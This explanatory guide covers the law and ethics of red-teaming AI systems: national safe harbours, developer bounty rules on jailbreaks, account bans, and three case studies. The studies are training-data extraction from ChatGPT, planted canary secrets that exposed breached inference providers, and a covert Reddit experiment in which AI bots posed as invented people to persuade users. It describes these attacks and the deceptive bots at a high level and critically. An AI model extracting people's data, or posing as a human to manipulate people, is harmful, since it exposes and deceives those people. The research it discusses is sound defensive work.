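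Supporters of reform also argue that informal reassurance is not enough. One researcher told The Record about admitting to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but a company can't buy insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance.

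The government worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. Someone caught inside a hospital's network could claim to have been looking for flaws, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. Industry representatives reply that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting criminals. This evidence is helpful but not conclusive, since some of these protections are new and a prosecutor who drops a weak case may not say why.

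Belgium's conditions answer much of the concern because they don't depend on the intruder's own account. To use the Belgian procedure, a thief would have to tell both the victim and a government agency about the break-in within a day, explain how to repeat it, and avoid selling anything, which few thieves would want to do. An intruder who notices that the victim has detected them and quickly sends in a report is a harder case. The CCB advises researchers to report before the owner starts to resist or the police start to investigate, and a late report would look suspicious when compared with the logs. An intruder might also report a flaw while secretly keeping a copy of the data. Conditions can prohibit this, but they don't help anyone detect it.

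The British proposal reported in May relied more on restricting who could use the defence. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy adviser to the government, objected that rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Accreditation is easy for prosecutors to verify, and Britain also relies on approved testers in its separate scheme for checking image models. But it is a poor test of good faith, since it can admit a tester who steals data and exclude a student who reports a flaw responsibly. A short reporting deadline would exclude more criminals and fewer researchers than accreditation would.

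### What the EU code offers outside testers

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code protects some outside testers from legal action, but only from companies that have signed it.

The protection is in the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, those that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models and to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to sue these evaluators, or retaliate in other ways, for testing the models or publishing their findings.

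Evaluators must meet several terms in return:

- They must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without express permission.
- They must not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If they do come across such data, they may collect only what is necessary, must not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They must not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
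- They must not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Publishing on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
- They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The last term also restricts the company, whose procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. An evaluator could therefore usually publish sooner than a researcher waiting out the CCB's 90 days.

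The promise seems to cover only evaluators who have gone through the company's selection process, not members of the public who find a flaw. It does not bind prosecutors, the users whose data a test exposes, or a small firm that builds a chatbot on a signatory's model, even though the leak may be in that firm's own software.

### One leaking chatbot in three countries

Ben, the hypothetical tester from the American comparison, got a chatbot to show him a stranger's tax return. He had his own account but no permission to test, and the company has no disclosure policy. The table shows what Ben would have to do if he, the company and its servers were all in one of the three countries.

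| | Belgium | Portugal | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Stop once the leak is clear. Send a short notice to the company and the CCB within 24 hours. | Stop once the leak is clear. Report immediately to the company, whoever is responsible for the data, and the CNCS. | The Computer Misuse Act sets no reporting duty, and reporting gives no defence. |
| First days | Send both a full report within 72 hours of the discovery. | Keep the tax return confidential and secure. | Data protection law limits what Ben may do with the tax return. |
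| Following weeks | Delete the tax return when the reporting procedure ends. Ask the CCB before publishing. | Delete the tax return within ten days of the fix. | The Act sets no deadline for deletion, and Ben can still face prosecution. |

Ben's first problem is that he can't be sure whether the tax return belongs to a real customer or the chatbot made it up, as language models can. Opening more files would help to settle the question but would also make his conduct harder to defend. Cleo's method of using two accounts and made-up files would safely show whether the leak is real. Belgium's rules leave time for this kind of check before the 24 hours begin, though Ben would be wise to do it the same day. Under the British proposal reported in May, he might have had to stop before he could find out whether the leak was real.

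Ben should record his exact prompts, the time of each attempt, the model version and how often the attack worked, so that the flaw is reproducible from his full report to Belgium. If the flaw also affects the developer of the underlying model, he needs to notify that company separately. He can ask the CCB to keep his identity confidential.

Ben's position is most awkward under British law. If the tax return appeared in response to an innocent question, he may not have committed an offence, because he did not intend to access it. If he was trying to get other people's files, he probably committed one, and his report to the company, though responsible, would also be a written admission. Even the test with two accounts is not clearly safe, because the company, not Ben, decides who may access its system and how.

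Belgium's procedure applies to systems located in Belgium, and the CCB warns that the procedure offers no protection from foreign law. The company's servers may well be in another country. A tester in Brussels whose prompts reach a data centre in Virginia could follow every Belgian rule and still need to rely on the US charging policy.

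## Permission from developers: HackerOne's 2026 safe harbour and company policies

Most hacking offences depend on a lack of authorisation, so the owner of a system can remove much of a tester's legal risk by giving permission in advance. Companies usually do this in a published policy. The researchers' project disclose.io offers a standard clause, *Safe Harbor*, that companies can copy. A company that uses it declares that research under its policy is authorised under anti-hacking law, promises not to sue researchers for bypassing technical controls, and exempts the research from any terms of service that would interfere with it.

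Authorisation protects a tester more than a promise not to sue, because written permission from the owner also makes a CFAA charge difficult to bring. The exemption from the terms of service also matters, because without it a tester would have to guess which of the company's documents takes priority.

A company can only give permission to test its own systems. GitHub, which hosts software code, warns researchers that it cannot bind third parties, such as a supplier whose systems a test also touches. It shares a report's details with an affected third party only if that party first commits not to sue the researcher. A company can't waive criminal law either. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly asking a model for certain content, particularly images, can be illegal in some places, even for red teaming.

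Companies also benefit from these statements. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, advises them that a clear authorisation may help distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach they would have to report. This is a useful incentive to adopt the statements, but it could also mean customers never learn that a stranger saw their files.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

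In 2022 HackerOne introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can make to security researchers. The promise uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith, so it may not cover research on bias or harmful output.

HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 to fill this gap. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, tests of robustness and research into unintended outputs, even if the work isn't traditional security research. HackerOne had earlier pressed the Justice Department to explain how its charging policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, thinks the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

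A company that adopts the AI safe harbour promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. It also grants a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service, and promises to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them over authorised research. The company can't make the third party drop its claim, but a letter from the company, as the system's owner, confirming that it gave permission would be useful evidence.

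The safe harbour applies only to the systems that a company has listed in its programme's scope. A bank could display HackerOne's AI badge but list only its website, in which case a tester who jailbroke its chatbot would have no protection. Companies need to be able to leave fragile systems off the list, and they can authorise tests only of systems that they own or control. If the bank rents the model behind its chatbot, a tester may also need permission from the model's developer.

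A programme may also restrict methods. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an AI testing tool, found that only two of 590 public programmes explicitly allowed automated scanning, while 131 banned it and 259 didn't mention it. According to pwnkit, HackerOne's code of conduct, updated in May 2026, no longer lets testers treat silence as consent. Many people now test models with automated attack tools, so this restriction could matter as much as the list of systems.

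HackerOne's guidance also says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The company should try to reach agreement with the researcher, and if they can't agree, both should look to the accepted practices of security research. HackerOne doesn't name an arbitrator, and accepted practice is much less settled for AI than for software, so a serious dispute could still end up in court. But a company that has accepted this rule would find it harder to call a researcher malicious just because the findings were embarrassing.

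The company also may not withdraw protection afterwards. Researchers take the legal risk when they run the test, so they need to know then whether they are protected. If a company could cancel protection later, it could use that threat to delay or soften a publication. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, reasoning that the protection never applied in that case. The exception is sensible, but a company can still try to withdraw protection by disputing the researcher's good faith.

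It is unclear which AI developers have adopted the new safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement mentions Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any adopters. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic closed its disclosure programme on HackerOne and moved all reports to its bug bounty on the same platform. HackerOne's record of the closed programme shows that Anthropic had adopted the Gold Standard safe harbour, but the entry for the AI safe harbour is blank (Anthropic, 2026). Both entries are blank in the record of the bug bounty. The blank entries don't prove that Anthropic rejected either safe harbour, but testers can't rely on them for protection.

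### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google allow

Anthropic's own safe harbour is narrower than HackerOne's. The company's public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks or harmful output. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, but its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the bounty policy. Someone who reports a jailbreak therefore had no clear permission to look for it.

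Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against in its guidance. But Anthropic generally presumes good faith in anyone who follows its rules. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already disclosed. A researcher who has run a test but not yet reported it may have less protection.

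OpenAI has gone further on jailbreaks. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, it extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although it refused to pay bounties for jailbreaks. It explained that safety problems in models are rarely separate bugs that can be fixed directly. OpenAI's short disclosure policy still refers testers to the bounty rules, but they should check that the current version keeps this protection.

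OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, also excludes jailbreaks, but it covers some unusual targets, including ways to evade an account ban. A tester who opens a second account after a ban might therefore be breaking the rules or demonstrating a flaw, depending on whether they report it. Testers who attack an agent through its connections to outside tools must also follow the terms of whoever runs those tools.

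Google started a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google encourages people to report them by other means. Google's general bounty is meant to cover any of its web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data, so a chatbot that leaked files might qualify there.

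xAI likewise directs jailbreak reports to a safety address. The security contact file that it published for the first half of 2026 contains no promise not to sue, and limits what a researcher could recover from xAI to $200.

A company may have good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, but if it uses the same list to decide what it pays for and what it authorises, jailbreak research is left unauthorised too. OpenAI's 2024 rules separated the two decisions, and other developers could do the same without spending anything on rewards.

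### Doing only what is needed to prove a flaw

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* bars testers from exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They must avoid other people's data and accounts, and must not keep any data they collect. If they come across someone's data by accident, they must say so in their report. The May 2026 bounty policy repeats these rules.

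Cleo, the hypothetical tester who found a leak using two of her own accounts and invented files, kept to this minimum. Once she has proved the flaw, she should not try thousands of account numbers to find out how many people it affects, because the company can investigate that itself. Since her files are invented, she can include screenshots in her report without exposing anyone.

Bounty rules can also tempt testers to go a step further than necessary. Anthropic closes theoretical reports, requires a working proof of concept, and lets testers combine flaws to show how serious the result would be. The safest course is for testers to send what they have and ask before continuing. Anthropic provides an address for such questions, and a message sent beforehand would be good evidence of care.

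OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's about what to do when a test goes wrong. If a flaw exposes other people's data, the tester must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. Anthropic's rule is better at preventing the exposure, so a careful tester would follow both.

The minimum is harder to define for a jailbreak, because one harmful answer proves that it worked once but not that it is universal. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants try to get answers to a set of harmful questions about biology, and Anthropic pays more if the answers are detailed and accurate. Because stopping at the first success would defeat the program's purpose, Anthropic limits the danger by choosing the testers, giving them special access to the model and controlling what they publish.

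### Account bans and the 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a technical safe harbour as well as a legal one, because a promise not to sue does little to help a tester who can no longer log in. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would not be the only judge of their good faith. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had banned by mistake. Both would cover research into any output that the developer's usage policy forbids.

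The proposal came from experience, as Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney suspended accounts most often and gave no refunds, so a researcher could lose hundreds of dollars. Some researchers chose tamer topics to avoid trouble. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said that researchers without connections to the big laboratories also feared hurting their chances of getting a job there. This evidence comes largely from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway.

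Developers have since made more progress on protecting researchers legally than on protecting their accounts. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal. In February 2025, however, Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A month later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented legal wording that developers could adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also proposed a coordination centre to pass each report to every company affected. HackerOne lists the research behind these proposals among the recommendations that its AI safe harbour follows.

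The EU code of practice requires outside evaluation in most cases, according to DLA Piper (2025), but Anthropic still claims the sole discretion that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. HackerOne's announcement contains no specific promise about accounts, so a company that adopts the AI safe harbour might still suspend a tester. However, the exemption from its terms would make the suspension harder to justify.

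Account bans often hurt researchers more than criminals. A criminal who loses an account can open another and has no reputation to protect, whereas a university researcher may need the same account for several other projects. If fear of a ban keeps researchers away from a model's worst weaknesses, criminals may come to understand those weaknesses better than the people trying to fix them.

Developers worry that people who misuse models would pose as researchers to keep their accounts. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request looks the same whether the user wants to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon can also claim to be testing the safeguards.

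Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how a person behaved, which someone could check afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it, so a safe harbour would give misusers nothing new. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a person planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about being sued over terms of service. It is less convincing for bans, which can stop harm before it happens. A finding of bad faith months later does not help if the user already has the instructions.

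The 2024 proposal offered two ways around this problem. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers and give them access through its own account keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a developer could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. A fast appeal seems the least that developers should provide. They could still stop suspicious activity at once, and a genuine researcher would lose a few days rather than a whole project. Research on weapons and other very dangerous topics probably requires some vetting in advance.

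### Vetted testers and embedded evaluators

Developers now vet users, but they mostly do it themselves. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' identities so that OpenAI can give its most capable models to people who defend computer systems. The models then refuse fewer legitimate requests, but the programme does not authorise anyone to attack OpenAI's own safeguards.

Other programmes do authorise such attacks. OpenAI runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen users' prompts and the model's responses. Accepted testers get free access to a version of its latest model with the same filters, so they can attack it without risking their ordinary accounts.

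In return, testers give up some independence. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the flaw, and from discussing the filters or models tested. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but it is harder to defend afterwards, when the public might want to know how badly a safeguard failed. Anthropic also chooses the testers and the questions, and decides which results count. Such a programme can improve a product, but its results are weak evidence that the product is safe.

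Vetting can also exclude good testers. A student with no affiliation may struggle to fill in the application, and someone who needs to stay anonymous can't apply at all. Longpre and colleagues found a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes.

Embedded evaluators, who work within a developer but belong to an outside organisation, have much deeper access. They can examine the developer's internal systems and practices as well as its released models. Their independence is fragile because they rely on the developer for access, and sometimes for money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) noted that developers usually gave outside assessors private access through individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely saw the terms, and developers could influence what the assessors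 published and when.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed safeguards in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have:

- full editorial control, with no payment that depends on what they find
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties
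- the right to publish, subject only to temporary redactions that protect interests such as privacy and security
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between a developer and its auditors. They also recommend safe harbours for good-faith research, provided that auditors follow established good practice.

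Even with all these conditions, embedding protects only the organisations that a developer lets in. It would not protect Ana, the hypothetical tester who jailbroke a chatbot through her own account. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

### State AI laws and authorised testing

An AI model may refuse to help a tester who has permission from a system's owner. For example, a tester hired by a hospital might ask a model to look for weaknesses in a scan of the hospital's network. The model's developer has no contract with the hospital and may not know whether the test is authorised. State laws on AI safety could make developers more cautious about such requests.

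Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten contained a safe harbour for good-faith research that uses an AI model, but they don't create offences for researchers. They mostly require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks.

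Disclose.io expects developers to respond by refusing more requests that could be either research or an attack. It presents this as an inference, and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. The bills also address risks far larger than those of an ordinary security test. California's law concerns more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers have to restrict abilities that could contribute to an attack on that scale in advance, and an authorised tester may need the same abilities.

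The wording of the bills affects how much authorised work they cover. A Michigan bill applies to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, whether or not the owner consented. California and several other states focus on models that act without meaningful human oversight. That excludes tests in which a person directs each step, but it could include an automated tool that the owner has allowed to run unattended.

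Connecticut's law avoids this problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, that damages data or a system or makes them unavailable. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, but points out that it is still not a safe harbour. The wording removes authorised tests from the risks that a developer must plan for, but the developer could still treat one as misuse and refuse to help the hospital's tester, or close their account.

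## Protecting personal data: three studies compared

A company that authorises a test can't consent on behalf of a stranger whose phone number turns up in a chatbot's output, or a forum member who unknowingly argues with a tester's bot. How well a test protects these people depends mostly on its design. In 2023 researchers extracted real people's details from ChatGPT. A team from the University of Zurich later experimented on Reddit users who didn't know they were taking part. In 2026 the security company Dragos looked for leaks using only made-up secrets.

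### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and they store some passages word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. If a memorised passage contains someone's contact details, a stranger may be able to get the model to print them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much memorised text an outsider could recover. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They counted a passage only if someone without access to the training data could write a prompt that made the model reproduce it exactly.

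The team began with nine open models whose training data anyone can download. Extracting text from these models revealed only what was already public, so the team could develop its method on them with little risk. It then tested nine models with unpublished training data, and finally GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a chat assistant, which hid the text it had memorised without removing it. ChatGPT therefore looked safe when tested with an existing method, with only 0.02% of its output belonging to passages copied from known web text. The team then found a type of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and produce training text about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. They estimated that the model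 had memorised about a gigabyte of text, so an attacker with more money could have recovered far more.

A language model can also invent a convincing phone number, so the team had to check that the text was real. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the team combined four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A match that long was very unlikely to be a coincidence. When the team compared the public data with news articles written later, it found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and it doubled that figure to be safe.

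This check misses any training text that is not in the collection. The team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, but only 70 of them were in the collection. The reported totals are therefore probably too low.

The team examined 15,000 outputs for personal data. It used search patterns for items such as phone numbers and email addresses, and a language model to flag anything the patterns missed. It then looked up each flagged detail in the collection. Real, memorised personal details appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones.

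These outputs came from an attack, so the figures don't mean that one in six ordinary ChatGPT answers leaked someone's details. The team also counted web addresses and social media handles as personal details, and these are often less sensitive than a home address. Nasr and colleagues reported recovering information about dozens of people.

The checking method helped protect those people because the team did not have to call a phone number, log in to an account or contact a stranger to confirm that the model had not made the details up. In the paper's main example, a person's email signature, the team blacked out most of the name and contact details. The paper also includes the 100 longest passages and an unedited transcript of one conversation. Printing raw output is riskier than printing counts, because someone has to read all of it first to make sure it identifies nobody.

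Anthropic's rule that testers should do only what is needed to prove a flaw would have stopped this study early, since one email signature is enough to show that the model can leak personal data. But the team wanted to measure how often the model leaks it, which takes thousands of outputs. A stricter design could still have kept less personal data. The software had already located each match in a public dataset, so it could have saved that location and the type of detail and deleted the text. People would then have needed to read only a small sample.

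The team discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. It also informed the developers of the other models in the study. The seven weeks before the report look slow beside Belgium's 24-hour limit, although the team says it did not realise at first that the strange output was training data. In early August, several other people independently found the trick behind the attack and posted about it, also without recognising that the model was printing training data. Waiting to publish therefore reduced the risk but could not keep the method secret.

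### Dragos's fake secrets

Many apps that use AI send each prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers. The prompt often goes through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Every company along the way can read the prompt, which might contain a password or a medical question. Customers can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, but they normally can't check whether the provider complies.

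*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on an experiment that tested this. A team led by HD Moore, the chief research officer at Dragos, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained canaries, the planted fake secrets described earlier, which included passwords, web addresses and access keys for Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked but opened an empty account.

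In *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, Faisal (2026) reports that the team used each secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider. The secrets existed nowhere else and were too long to guess, so anyone who tried to log in with one must have obtained it from that prompt, directly or through somebody else. The team could then look up when it had sent the prompt and to which provider.

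The design exposed no other customer's data, because the prompts contained only Dragos's own secrets. A tester who broke into a provider to look for signs of theft would probably have seen other customers' prompts, and would have needed permission to enter. Dragos instead acted as an ordinary customer and waited for the thieves to come to it, which also avoided most of the legal difficulty over unauthorised access.

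Intruders had stolen data from at least three providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post that quotes Moore's findings at length, describes the largest theft, in which intruders took a couple of hundred keys in late October. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the intruders were reading prompts as they arrived.

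In two of the three breaches, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes this explanation: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Other leaks involved no break-in. On one marketplace, the lowest bidder handles the request, and sellers could switch on logging and read their customers' prompts. Some sellers then tried to log in to servers that Dragos had set up as bait, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an account in Chinese by the privacy community anoni.net. These sellers seemed to be individuals using home internet connections.

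A canary can be triggered without theft. After OpenRouter published its response to the research, the Chinese developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some prompts, including prompts marked for zero data retention, and automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax switched the system off for the affected routes, deleted the stored addresses, and said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties. Its customers may still object, since a web address can be private. But a visit to a link is weaker evidence of malice than an attempt to log in with a stolen key, because security software often opens links to check them. A researcher who sees only a visit should ask the company to explain it before accusing the company of theft.

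An unused canary key is weak evidence that a prompt stayed private, because a thief may read the prompt and ignore the key or recognise it as bait. Canaries therefore give a minimum number of leaks, but they can't show that a provider is safe or how many real customers lost data in the same breach.

#### What risk remains

A canary has to look real enough for intruders to use. The intruders often tried Dragos's keys within hours. They listed storage, searched for more passwords and tried to create their own user accounts, making tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. If Dragos had given the account more permissions than it needed, the intruders might have been able to use it to attack someone else. Anyone who copies this method should give the bait account as few permissions as possible, set a spending limit and arrange an immediate alert when someone logs in.

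The experiment also produced some personal data, because logs of login attempts contain internet addresses, some from home connections. The owners of those connections may be dishonest, or an intruder may have taken over an innocent person's computer. Researchers should protect these logs and avoid publishing the addresses.

The biggest remaining risk was to the providers' real customers, because intruders who took the fake keys could probably read those customers' prompts too. A researcher who sees a stolen key in July should warn the provider then, even if the experiment runs until November and the warning might affect its results.

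Dragos did not name the three breached providers in its report. This spared them some attention from other attackers, but customers couldn't tell whether they were affected. OpenRouter could reach some of those customers directly. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after the Dragos report, says that OpenRouter had notified all potentially affected customers and removed three providers from its service. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter itself had not been breached, and it is now adapting Dragos's method to run regular checks.

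### The covert Reddit experiment

The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in a real debate. The study examined a model's behaviour rather than a security flaw, but it raises the same question of what a tester may do to people who have not agreed to a test. The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply persuades them, they award its author a "delta".

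*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how AI-powered accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, presumably because the accounts sometimes commented more than once on the same post. Nobody told the forum's members or moderators at the time.

The team assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, the team used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, to match the forum's style. In the third, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The commenting models then used this profile to tailor their arguments.

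Some of the comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

The team reported that people awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of those based only on the post and 9% of those in the forum's style. The rate for human comments was 3%. These figures come from 478 posts. The team discarded the others, more than half of those the bots had answered, because users had deleted them. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unpleasant exchange, the published rates could be too high.

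#### The ethics review

The team's summary says that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described the committee's role more cautiously. Ho (2025) quotes a spokeswoman who said that the committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and that one of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. According to the university, the committee had also advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding.

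A researcher checked every comment before it went online to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. This could catch an insult or a dangerous suggestion, but it did not stop the false identities, which suggests that the reviewers focused on each comment's wording and thought too little about the deception behind it. The reviewers also belonged to the team that wanted the results.

#### The response

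The moderators learned of the experiment after it ended. They told the forum's members and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media reported that Reddit was issuing formal legal demands against the researchers.

The university said that the researchers would not publish the results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university also promised a stricter ethics review, which would include consulting online communities before experimenting on them. Withholding the results denies the team a reward for breaking the rules, but it can't undo the profiling. It also deprives the public of some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify the risk, although Retraction Watch has made the team's summary available.

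#### Why a useful aim did not settle the matter

The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Their aim was reasonable. If anyone can cheaply run bots that persuade people better than humans do, voters and platforms need to know. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching them and may not have behaved as they would in a real argument. The Zurich team also reported that no user had raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments. It could hardly have learned this if it had announced the experiment.

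The forum's users bore the risk, not the researchers. People who post in a debating forum have agreed to hear opposing arguments from strangers, but not to let a research team profile them or to confide in a machine that pretends to have survived a sexual assault. The promise of useful results does not entitle researchers to consent on their behalf.

The team could also have learned a lot with less deception. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the moderators, who pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Downloaded discussions can't show whether someone changes their mind in a live exchange. To test that, the team could have recruited people who agreed to debate a mixture of humans and bots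 without knowing which was which. It could also have asked the moderators to announce that some comments over the next few months might come from AI, and to let people opt out. Either design would have been less realistic, but probably good enough to test the main claim.

The profiling is particularly hard to defend. Personalised comments were barely more persuasive than those based only on the post, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The team couldn't have known this beforehand, but it could have started with the treatment that used no personal information. If those comments had proved far more persuasive than human ones, the team could have warned about AI persuasion without profiling anybody.

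Ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to deceive people, usually on the condition that the risk is low, the deception is necessary, and the researchers explain it to the participants afterwards. The Zurich team planned to tell the forum when the experiment ended. But a general announcement may not reach someone who has deleted their post and left, and it gives people no chance to refuse before the harm is done.

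### Safeguards from the first prompt to publication

The safest test uses invented data and the tester's own accounts, as the hypothetical tester Cleo did. Dragos showed that this also works on a much larger scale. Outsiders can't use invented data to test what a released model has memorised, because only the developer could have added it to the training data. But they can start with text that contains no personal information. Nasr and colleagues also got ChatGPT to reproduce complete poems, parts of novels and the summary of a scientific paper. A long copied poem proves memorisation without exposing anybody. The researcher needs personal data only to show that the model leaks it too, and a few examples may be enough.

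If a real record appears anyway, the tester should stop. Stopping takes preparation when a program is sending thousands of prompts overnight. The patterns that Nasr and colleagues used to find phone numbers and email addresses after the attack could also run during a test and pause it at the first match. A study that measures how often a model leaks personal data can't stop at the first record. Its researchers should decide in advance how many outputs they need, explain why fewer would not be enough, and get someone outside the team to agree.

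Testers who find personal data should keep as little of it as possible. They can write a useful report without including the record itself. For example, they can state that a tax return appeared at 3:14 pm in response to a certain prompt, and list the types of information in it. If the company needs to identify the record, the tester can send an internal reference number or a small part of the text. Some researchers replace a record with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from it, so that the company can look for a match in its own files. Hashes protect phone numbers poorly, because an attacker can calculate the code for every possible number and see which one matches.

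Encryption protects the remaining copy if someone steals the laptop. The tester should also encrypt the report they send and limit who has the key. But encryption does not help if the tester pastes the record into another online service. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to find sensitive details, which is a sensible way to sort thousands of outputs. Given Dragos's findings, a researcher doing the same would be wise to run the model on their own computer.

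When researchers delete personal data, they have to include the less obvious copies, such as automatic backups, screenshots on a phone, attachments in sent mail and their chat history with the company's own product. Belgium and Portugal have rules on when to delete data. Elsewhere, a researcher can agree on a date with the company and confirm in writing when the data has been deleted.

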